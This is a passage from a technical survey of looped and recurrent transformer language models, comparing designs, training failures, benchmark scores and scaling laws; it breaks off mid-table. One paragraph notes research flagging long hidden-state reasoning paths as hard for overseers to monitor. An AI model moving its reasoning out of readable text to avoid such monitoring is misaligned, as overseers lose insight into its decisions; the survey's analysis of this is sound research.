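When TRM appeared, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than most large language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini (3.0%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.9%). Language models have since scored much higher. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* reports 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an ARC Prize result of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best looped solver mentioned here, CHARM, reached 36.0%.

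These scores are only roughly comparable. The HRM and TRM scores come from the public test set, while ARC Prize tests language models on unpublished problems. The small solvers' results can also be hard to reproduce. When Li, Muhtar and colleagues ran the released TRM on ARC-AGI-2, it scored 4.6%. The two kinds of system differ by several orders of magnitude in size and amount of training data, so comparing their scores cannot establish whether recurrence is useful. The scores do show that a tiny looped network can do surprisingly well on a narrow task, and that its early lead on ARC-AGI did not last.

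### From small networks to large ones

Small experiments are well suited to finding causes. Kohli and colleagues could compare a shared block with separate layers at the same depth and on the same facts, and Sesodia and colleagues could replace a hidden state and see the answer change. Outside researchers can rarely do either with a commercial language model. Even controlled comparisons can depend on training settings, however. For the 32 separate layers, the choice of learning rate made the difference between no successes and four out of five.

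It is much less clear how far the findings carry over to large models. The largest network in the ring experiment had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 18 tokens. In the experiments on stored facts, each entity had its own token, with none of the ambiguity of natural language. Among the networks tested, size did not change the main results. Wang and colleagues found that larger transformers learned in fewer steps but still could not combine the held-back facts. Kohli and colleagues found that larger looped networks extrapolated no further than smaller ones, relative to the length of the chains they had learned.

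The training also differs. The ring task has one correct point at every step, and the training examples covered every distance. Ordinary text rarely provides either, and Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that a looped language model would learn to move forward one step per round without them.

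## Language models trained to reason in hidden loops

Several groups have trained looped transformers with up to a few billion parameters on ordinary text. These models still generate one token at a time, and they can use a written chain of thought in addition to their loops.

### Inside the loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, present Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two entry layers turn the text into hidden states, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two exit layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. For an input x and r loops:

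e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(s_r)

P stands for the entry layers, R for the core and C for the exit layers. Each s contains one hidden state per token. The core includes attention, so tokens exchange information in every loop. With 32 loops, a signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

The core receives e again in every loop and first uses a small linear layer to combine it with the current state into one vector of the usual length. An old method for finding square roots shows why this helps. The method finds the root of e by starting from any positive guess s and repeatedly replacing it with (s + e/s)/2. For e = 9, a first guess of 1 leads to 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001, while a first guess of 20 leads to 10.2, 5.6, 3.6, 3.05 and 3.0004. The method corrects a bad guess because it uses the 9 at every step.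 If the 9 were available only at the start, the guess would have to preserve it through all the steps. Similarly, the random s₀ is meant to train the core to reach the same result from any starting point.

The number of loops varies randomly during training, with an average of 32. It is usually somewhat lower and occasionally much higher, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed number.

Training also computes how each weight affected the error by tracing the computation backwards. Storing the intermediate results of every traced loop takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues trace back through only the last eight loops, so memory use does not depend on the total number of loops. The entry layers still learn because their output e enters each of those eight loops directly.

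Huginn can also stop looping early on easy tokens without extra training, once its prediction hardly changes between loops. On exam questions, moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. Early stopping lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a later family of models from ByteDance and several universities, which has a trained exit gate that resembles Graves's halting unit. After each loop, the gate gives a probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the cumulative probability passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the cumulative probability is 0.1 after one loop, 0.55 after two and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.82 after three. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after the third loop.

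Without intervention, such a gate tends to choose the last loop every time. Later loops predict slightly better at first, so they receive more of the training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over all loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop reduces the prediction error enough. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller Ouro model then reached 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when it always ran four.

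### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens, a large share of which were code and mathematics. The table shows how its scores change with the number of loops. SciQ contains fairly simple science questions, ARC-Challenge contains harder ones, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
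| SciQ | 47.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| HellaSwag | 29.3% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| MMLU | 23.6% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |

Huginn's score on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, barely improves after eight loops, while its other scores are still rising at 32. Its HellaSwag score rises another 20 points after eight loops in Geiping and colleagues' figures, although they write that it is close to its peak by then. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and 42.1% with 32, writing out its reasoning in both cases.

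The useful number of loops also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, gains stopped after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. More loops apparently let the model use more of the information in the prompt.

To test what an ordinary model of this size could do, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that always ran the core once. The first column does not show this, because a model trained for 32 loops will naturally do badly with one. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored 2.2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10.2%. The looped model had used far more computation by then, so the result shows that loops help at a fixed size, but not that they are an efficient use of computation.

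Huginn was a proof of concept and is weak by ordinary standards. OLMo 2, a conventional model with seven billion parameters trained on about five times as much data, scored 66.2% on the same word problems.

### Ouro

Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, with no separate entry or exit layers, and each loop receives only the output of the one before. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, for a depth of 96, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, for a depth of 192. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Huginn's. After every loop, not just the last, training compared the model's predictions with the actual text.

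Zhu and colleagues also made "Thinking" versions, which they trained further on written solutions to problems. These models combine loops with a long chain of thought. The OlympiadBench problems in the table come from mathematics and science olympiads.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
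| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and scores peak near four loops, the number used in training. Further loops lower exam scores only slightly, but the larger Thinking model loses almost half its olympiad score by the eighth loop. The difference may arise because small errors have many chances to accumulate in a long written solution.

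The smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with almost three times as many parameters. On MMLU, it scored lower than Qwen3-4B, at 67.4% to 73.2%. The models were trained on different data, so the loops may not account for all of Ouro's advantage in mathematics. Four loops take about as much computation per token as one pass through a model with four times as many layers.

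In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the Ouro and Huginn designs using models of the same size (730 million parameters) and depth (112 layers), all trained on 336 billion tokens. Adding separate entry and exit layers to the Ouro design raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%, but left recall of trivia unchanged. Re-injecting the input as well raised scores by four to seven points on tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as writing a program to a specification, but lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.6 points. Starting from random numbers had no consistent benefit. The complete Huginn design did better than the Ouro design on all ten tests.

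### Adding loops to an existing model

Converting an ordinary trained model takes less compute than training a looped one from scratch. Because all layers add to the same hidden state, a middle block of layers can take its own output as input without much adjustment. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 models, each with about a billion parameters. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, they kept the first four as entry layers, the last four as exit layers and eight in between as the looped core, and discarded the other six.

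Removing layers damages a model, so the researchers first trained the looped TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to repair it. They then trained it on a mixture of web text, general instructions and mathematics. They gradually raised the average number of loops to four, which saved computation early in training.

| TinyLlama version | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
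| Unlooped, same further training | 45.2% | 12.8% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Looped, 1 loop | 26.5% | 9.7% | 31.6% | 36.2% |
| Looped, 32 loops | 51.2% | 14.2% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

The looped version led by six points on word problems and was about level on the other tests, despite having 27% fewer parameters outside the vocabulary tables. Without the repair stage, it did worse than the unlooped model on ARC-Challenge. In a separate test with Llama layers, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a looped model trained from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with a converted one.

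They say no one has yet worked out how to build models that can use extra loops to solve harder problems than those in training. The table does not show this ability, because better scores on the same kind of problem may only mean that the state has settled.

### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues argue that loops help a model combine the facts it knows but do not let it store more of them. To test storage, they trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a birth date, university, employer and two other attributes. They then used the models' predictions to calculate how much information each model had memorized. Models with and without loops stored about two bits per parameter. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a model with ten million parameters could store about 2.3 million birthdays, and looping it four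 times would not increase that number.

The test of combination uses nested arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. The network must have learned the tables for single operations and must apply them in the right order without writing out any steps. The column headings give the maximum expression length.

| Network | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
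| 3 layers, used once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The last four networks all have a depth of twelve, so the large differences between them at length 24 come from sharing weights. A network with separate layers has to learn the tables again in each layer that uses them, as in Kohli and colleagues' experiments on stored facts. But looping alone is not enough, since six layers used twice did no better than twelve separate layers.

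In another test, looped networks needed fewer examples than unlooped ones to learn to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" but with three links instead of two.

The results of Huang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the distinction also holds for models trained on ordinary text. An unlooped model with 28 layers scored 25.2% on trivia questions and 29.1% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A model with 112 separate layers, and about four times as many parameters, scored 38.8% and 64.2%. The looped model with entry and exit layers scored 28.6% and 62.0%, with the same size as the 28-layer model and the same depth as the 112-layer one. Looping recovered 94% of the larger model's gain on word problems but only 25% of its gain on trivia.

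The evidence that a model's capacity to store facts depends on its number of parameters is therefore fairly good, though the direct measurement only covers models with up to 40 million parameters. The limit matters less when the facts are in the prompt. On a set of elementary science questions, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact.

### Hidden vectors in place of written steps

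Another approach keeps the layers unchanged and feeds the final hidden state back as the next input. The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and others introduced in 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After several hidden steps, the model returns to writing words.

If the model has L layers and takes k hidden steps before it answers, the longest chain of computation is (k + 1) × L layers. For a model with 24 layers and six hidden steps, that is 168. Each hidden step takes up a position in the sequence, unlike a pass through a loop, so later tokens can attend to it. The drawback is that the context grows with each step, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out in comparing the two methods. Training is also slower, because the model has to compute the hidden steps one after another.

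### Carrying a state across the text

Neither loops nor occasional hidden steps give the model a state that it updates at every token. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why loops are not enough. Each time a model combines its current state with a new token, the result appears at a higher layer than the previous state. Lower layers cannot access that result at the next token, so the next update has to happen at a still higher layer. Loops add more layers, but with any fixed number of loops, the state eventually reaches the top layer and cannot be updated again.

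Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". Research on Google's Gemma 2 found that the model interpreted the word as "river bank" only in its deeper layers. If the model is later asked whether there is a cash machine at the bank, its lower layers start again from the ambiguous word, and it may answer yes. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of tracking need only logarithmic depth, as in the doubling method. Their argument applies to updates without such a shortcut.

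A remedy is to send the top hidden state at each token back to the bottom of the network at the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, do this with a small addition to an ordinary transformer. If h is the top hidden state at the previous token and e is the vector for the token just written, the next input is

(Wₕh) ⊙ σ(Wₑe)

Wₕ and Wₑ are trained matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the written token determines how much of each entry passes through. The two matrix multiplications add less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

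The name refers to how much information returns to the bottom layer. In an ordinary model, only the written token returns, and it carries at most 16 bits if the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. A hidden state, by contrast, contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. An ordinary model can also use earlier hidden states through attention, but only in layers above the one that produced them.

Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that this widens the path between tokens without lengthening it. An ordinary model with L layers that writes T tokens already performs about T × L dependent steps, but this path passes through the written tokens. The new design adds a second path that runs entirely through hidden states. For a model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path grows from 32 layers to about 32,000. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues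 (2026) therefore single out scaled-up versions of this design as especially concerning for monitoring AI systems. They count Coconut's hidden steps as unreadable too.

Exact training would have to process the text one token at a time. Wang, Cai and colleagues approximate this by running the network over the whole text several times, processing all tokens in parallel on each pass. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each token also receives the top hidden state that the first pass computed for the previous token. Each later pass uses the states from the pass before it, so k passes cover a chain of k − 1 handovers. Three passes were enough in practice, although nobody knows exactly why.

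They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, using a single pass for three quarters of the tokens. The table below shows scores after instruction tuning. The two middle columns are for the same model with feedback off and on, respectively. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts works.

| Test | Ordinary model, 400B tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary model, 1T tokens |
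|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The gains from feedback are consistent but small, between about one and four points. Because of the extra passes, training this model took as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the model did some of the reasoning in its hidden states instead. This effect was weaker after tuning on ordinary written solutions.

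*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, adds more steps to a similar design. Its model also passes its top hidden state from token to token, and can insert a "thought token" after each written one. A thought token is an extra pass through the same layers. It starts from the hidden state, and its result feeds into the next written token.

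They measured the models' text prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions, where lower is better.

| Model | 16-layer version | 20-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| With carried state | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| With carried state and one thought token | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| With carried state and twice the layers | 0.780 | 0.741 |

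On average, using one thought token gave 89% of the improvement that doubling the layers gave, with about half the parameters of the doubled model. Writing a token took 2.3 times as long as in the ordinary transformer, about as long as with twice the layers. Removing the link from each thought token to the next written token eliminated much of the advantage over an earlier thought-token method, which supports the idea that the carried state itself is useful. But a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily better at multi-step reasoning, as the mixed results of Saunshi and colleagues show.

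The most thorough form of recurrence is still only a proposal. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model with 48 decoder layers that carries its state through every token of the prompt and the answer, so the hidden path would be 48,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens. Zhang proposes training it exactly, with the decoder processing one token at a time, and writes that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

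### Why training goes wrong

Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, each loop mixed the tokens' hidden states a little more, until every token had the same hidden state. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run succeeded after Geiping and colleagues lowered the learning rate and changed the normalization, the operation that rescales hidden states to a standard size. The problems had not appeared in small test models, because almost any arrangement worked at that size.

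Ouro started with eight loops, but its training error jumped repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues suspect that small disturbances grew as they passed back through so many repetitions of the same weights. They reduced the loops to four and used larger batches of text.

The carried state had a similar problem. When Wang, Cai and colleagues trained with at most two passes, predictions got worse once the state was fed back for more passes than in training. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches kept the state stable, even after 1,000 passes.

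### Loops that run too long

A stable loop should approach a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. In the square-root example, the fixed point is 3. A nearby state moves towards the fixed point if each loop shrinks the difference between them. If each loop multiplies that difference by 0.9, less than 1% of it is left after 50 loops. If the factor is 1.1, the difference grows more than a hundredfold over the same 50 loops.

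*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to reduce Ouro's decline. During training, its method, STARS, estimates the largest such factor, penalizes the model when that factor is too high, and varies the number of loops. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the smaller Ouro model fell by 20.47% from its peak after eight loops. With STARS, the fall was 8.26% and the peak was 4.01% higher.

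A looped model's hidden states can stabilize and still produce wrong answers. Yang and colleagues trained one-layer networks to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran them for more loops. When normalization applied only inside the layer, the hidden states kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When it also applied to the layer's output, the states stayed within bounds but settled at values that gave wrong answers.

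Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, found that looped models can fail for reasons other than growing hidden states. Ouro normalizes its state between loops, and they removed this step from the trained model. On true-or-false questions about logic circuits, the larger model's accuracy fell from 64% to zero at four loops because it no longer answered either true or false, although its hidden states had at most doubled in size.

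They then trained small networks of 19 million parameters from scratch, with and without normalization between loops. The networks without it did at least as well at the number of loops used in training and better at other numbers. Removing this normalization from Ouro was evidently harmful because the model had been trained with it. A looped model's exit layers learn to decode the states that occur in training, and any change to the loop, including extra repetitions, can produce states they cannot decode.

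### Memory and speed

A looped model stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that this memory and the time per token both grow in proportion to the number of loops.

A fairly simple solution to the memory problem is to store keys and values from fewer loops. After processing the prompt with all four loops, Ouro can keep only the last loop's keys and values for the tokens it generates. This cuts the memory for those tokens to a quarter and barely changes the GSM8K score, from 78.9% to 78.85%, though the MATH-500 score falls by two points. Keeping only the first loop's keys and values instead lowers the GSM8K score to 18.7%. Huginn can likewise overwrite old entries and store only four loops' worth, with no drop in its score on a conversation benchmark.

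The extra computation from looping is harder to avoid. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about as much computation per token as training a conventional model with 32 billion. Starting from an existing model and gradually raising the number of loops both reduce the computation needed for training, and stopping the loops early saves some time when the model is in use.

Early stopping complicates reinforcement learning because the standard software for quickly generating a model's attempts assumes that every token takes the same path through the network. Zhu and colleagues tried two workarounds with Ouro, but neither improved on the starting model. Le and colleagues report better results for a later method, RLTT, which applies the reward for a finished answer to the predictions of every loop instead of only the last. With answers limited to 2,048 tokens, the larger Thinking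 model scored 86.0% on MATH-500 when trained with RLTT and 71.6% when only the last loop was rewarded.

### Whether each loop is a reasoning step

A model that scores better with more loops may be refining a single guess rather than performing a step of an argument in each loop.

To look for signs of reasoning in Ouro, Zhu and colleagues asked it whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed for only 361 pairs. Simple classifiers could not reliably predict a loop's answer from the hidden states at the end of the previous loop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states determine the answer, whereas a written chain of thought may justify a decision the model has already made.

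The results show that later loops change the answer, but not that the model reasons towards it. If the two possible answers were equally common, unrelated guesses would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% suggests that the model leaned towards one answer after two loops and towards the other after four. It could shift this way without reaching any intermediate conclusions.

Huginn's hidden states take longer to settle for the key words of a question than for other words, and in numerical problems some move in circles. Geiping and colleagues did not train the model to do either. But these patterns do not show what a loop computes, whereas the probes of Sesodia and colleagues did for points on a ring.

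The clearest case of a language model computing one reasoning step per loop is a model that was explicitly taught the steps. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, added loops to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small conventional model, and trained it on a task with known intermediate results. The model learned to compute one step in each loop and kept doing so when it was trained further with only its final answers graded. It was at least 70% accurate on problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the longest in training. Training only six million added parameters worked almost as well overall as training 180 million (83.8% against 84.0%). A pretrained language model can therefore learn to reason step by step in its hidden states. However, Huginn and Ouro were not taught what to compute in each loop, and there is no comparable evidence that they reason this way.

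## Comparisons at equal cost: loops against more layers and parameters

Huginn and Ouro improved with more loops, but the extra computation could instead have gone into more layers, wider layers or more training text. Whether loops outperform these alternatives depends largely on which resource a comparison holds equal.

### What a comparison holds equal

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, start with an ordinary 20-layer model and loop all but the first two and last two layers. They can either shrink the middle block so that the total depth, counting repeats, stays at 20, or keep all 16 middle layers and repeat them. The table compares the two choices for eight loops. The cache holds the keys and values for one text of about 4,000 tokens.

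| Middle of the network | Depth | Parameters | Operations per token | Weights in memory | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, used once | 20 | 1,136 million | 3.1 billion | 2.55 GB | 0.71 GB |
| 2 layers, 8 loops | 20 | 350 million | 3.3 billion | 0.98 GB | 0.71 GB |
| 16 layers, 8 loops | 132 | 1,146 million | 20.0 billion | 2.57 GB | 4.71 GB |

An equal-depth comparison pairs the first model with the second, which has less than a third of the parameters. An equal-parameter comparison pairs the first with the third, which does more than six times as much computation per token. If the first and third train on the same text, the looped model uses six times as much training compute, so with equal compute it could train on only about a sixth as much text.

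### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Researchers fit it to many training runs. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A simple scaling law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−γ)

C is the training computation, and E is the loss that remains however much computation is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent γ determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. If γ is 0.11, using ten times the computation removes about 22% of the loss above E.

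A better design can lower A or raise γ. Lowering A saves the same share of computation at every scale, whereas raising γ saves a share that grows with the compute budget. If loops raised γ, their advantage over ordinary transformers would increase as models grew.

### Equal parameters and equal data

Looped models do well against ordinary transformers that have the same number of parameters and read the same text. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) present a looped model that limits how much its hidden state can grow between loops. It had a lower loss than ordinary transformers of the same size trained on the same data, and on other tests it matched ordinary models up to twice its size. They also found that the best way to divide a computation budget between loops and training text is to increase both together as the budget grows.

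These results apply to models of fixed size. Without loops, such a model gains less and less from additional training text, so at some point loops become a better use of computation. But *Parcae* does not show that a looped model beats an ordinary one whose size is also chosen to suit the compute budget.

In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also hold the amount of text equal. They trained their main model, U-MoLT, and a conventional model, OLMo3, at three sizes on 400 billion tokens each. The largest pair are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward networks and a router chooses a few for each token.

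| Size | Perplexity, OLMo3 | Perplexity, U-MoLT | Ten-task average, OLMo3 | Ten-task average, U-MoLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 15.64 | 14.86 | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 13.86 | 13.15 | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| 3 billion (mixture of experts) | 13.99 | 13.24 | 60.1% | 62.2% |

In a separate pair of runs at the smallest size, U-MoLT needed 233 billion tokens to reach the loss that OLMo3 reached after 400 billion. But in the team's tests on models with 113 million parameters, training with two loops took twice the computation per token. If the same holds for the larger model, U-MoLT's 233 billion tokens took as much computation as 466 billion would for OLMo3, about 16% more than OLMo3 actually used.

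U-MoLT avoids most of the extra computation after training. Each loop starts from the token's original vector and reads what the previous loop stored at earlier tokens, so it doesn't depend on the same token's previous loop. During generation, each new token can therefore pass through the layers once and still use the results of earlier passes. This shortcut barely changed the model's predictions. In a test with 113-million-parameter models, U-MoLT took 997 milliseconds to process a 4,096-token prompt and run 64 generation steps, compared with 1,001 milliseconds for OLMo3.

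### The exchange rate between repeated and distinct layers

Schwethelm and colleagues held depth equal to measure how much a repeated layer is worth. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops and a depth of 20, using six computation budgets, the largest about 50 times the smallest. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N₂ the number in the looped block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The exponent φ measures how well repeating a block substitutes for adding new ones. A value of 1 would mean that repeating a block is as good as adding new ones, and a value of 0 would mean that repeating it achieves nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

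For example, one model could run a single block of four layers four times, while another runs four distinct blocks of four layers. Both models also have two entry layers and two exit layers, and each layer has 50 million parameters.

- **Parameters.** The model with distinct blocks stores 20 layers, or one billion parameters. The looped model stores eight layers and a small component that feeds the input back into each loop, for about 410 million.
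- **Computation.** Both apply 20 layers to each token, so they cost about the same to train and run.
- **Value of the loops.** Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the looped block is worth 4 × 1.89 ≈ 7.6 distinct layers, not 16. With the entry and exit layers, the looped model is worth 11.6 layers, or about 580 million parameters.
- **Expected loss.** On the same text, the looped model should do about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, which would need only 58% of the computation. The part of its loss that depends on model size should be about 11% larger than for the billion-parameter model.

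Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a pair of roughly this size on 47 billion tokens. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, so it typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. This run used about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, and the gap was still within the range found there for four loops (0.05 to 0.08 nats). The looped model's disadvantage showed no sign of disappearing with scale.

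The exchange rate also depends on how the loop works and how it is trained. Tracing errors back through only the later half of the loops, a shortcut similar to Huginn's, lowered φ to 0.38. The loss still improved, because the saved computation allowed training on more text. Giving the loop two parallel hidden states that it can mix (hyperconnections) raised φ to 0.65. The looped model in the example would then be equivalent to an ordinary model with about 690 million parameters. With hyperconnections, a two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary model at some compute budgets, but the ordinary model did not have hyperconnections.

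### Whether loops change the exponent

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, compared designs at equal training computation, tuning the model size, amount of training text and training settings for each. The designs differ in three respects.

The first is a "boundary operator", which normalizes the hidden state and adds back the output of the entry layers. Looped models often do something similar between loops, but the operator also works in a model without loops. The second is whether repeated passes through the middle layers share weights. The third is growth, which here means starting training with two passes and switching to four partway through.

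The table shows how many times more computation an ordinary transformer needs to reach the same loss. The figures for shared weights at 10¹⁸ operations and for two shared passes at 10²⁰ follow from ratios that Chen and colleagues report.

| Design | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
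| Two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

All these advantages grow with scale, so the exponent improves. But two shared passes do no better than one pass with the boundary operator, which means the operator accounts for nearly all of the looped model's advantage. Growth improves the results further, and it also works with separate weights. Sharing weights brings no benefit and requires 6% to 16% more computation to reach the same loss.

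Chen and colleagues tested their prediction on a model that grew to 7.4 billion parameters, with separate weights for each layer. It used eight times the largest compute budget in the original fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. An ordinary transformer would have needed an estimated 1.8 times as much computation to match it. This is good evidence that depth can help more than it does in standard designs, but the model's layers were distinct rather than looped.

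### Where the studies disagree

The results of *Parcae* differ from those of Schwethelm and colleagues mainly because the two comparisons hold different quantities equal. A value of φ between 0 and 1 predicts both results. Repeating a block without shrinking it raises the model's effective size, so the looped model performs better at equal parameters and data. Replacing distinct layers with repeated ones lowers the effective size, so the looped model performs worse at equal depth.

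The same explanation does not account for why Schwethelm and colleagues got different results from Chen and colleagues, because both compare models at equal training computation and let model size vary. Models with two loops did worse than an ordinary transformer by 0.03 to 0.06 nats in one study and better in the other.

The two papers agree that shared weights do worse than separate weights at the same depth, but they differ on how much. At three budgets for which Chen and colleagues give fitted losses, sharing raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.014 nats. Their designs also share fewer layers. Their smallest two-pass model in that comparison repeats three of its eight stored layers, while Schwethelm and colleagues' two-loop model repeats eight of twelve.

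The boundary operator is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues apply it before the exit layers as well as between passes, and removing it there reduced the advantage of looping. Training settings also matter, since the one-pass model with the operator lost its improvement in the exponent when Chen and colleagues gave it the settings tuned for an ordinary transformer. Schwethelm and colleagues used one learning rate for all designs but checked that it was close to the best for each. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

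Chen and colleagues also cite *SMELT*, a concurrent study of looped mixture-of-experts models by Shaowen Wang and others. *SMELT* found savings in computation that grow with scale, but its data and design were proprietary. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, weight sharing alone did not improve the exponent.

### Prediction loss and reasoning scores

Average loss may be a poor measure of reasoning because most tokens in ordinary text do not depend on a long chain of steps. Suppose 2% of tokens do, and a looped model's loss is 0.5 nats lower on those tokens but 0.03 nats higher on the rest. Its average loss would be 0.019 nats higher, despite the large improvement on the tokens that require multi-step reasoning.

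The experiment by Saunshi and others with 24 layer applications is an example of such a split, since the looped model predicted text worse but solved more mathematical word problems. That was the most favourable of four looped designs, however. Le and colleagues compare all four with the same 24-layer model:

| Looped design | Difference in mathematics score |
|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2 loops | +5.0 points |
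| 8 layers, 3 loops | −0.9 |
| 6 layers, 4 loops | +0.5 |
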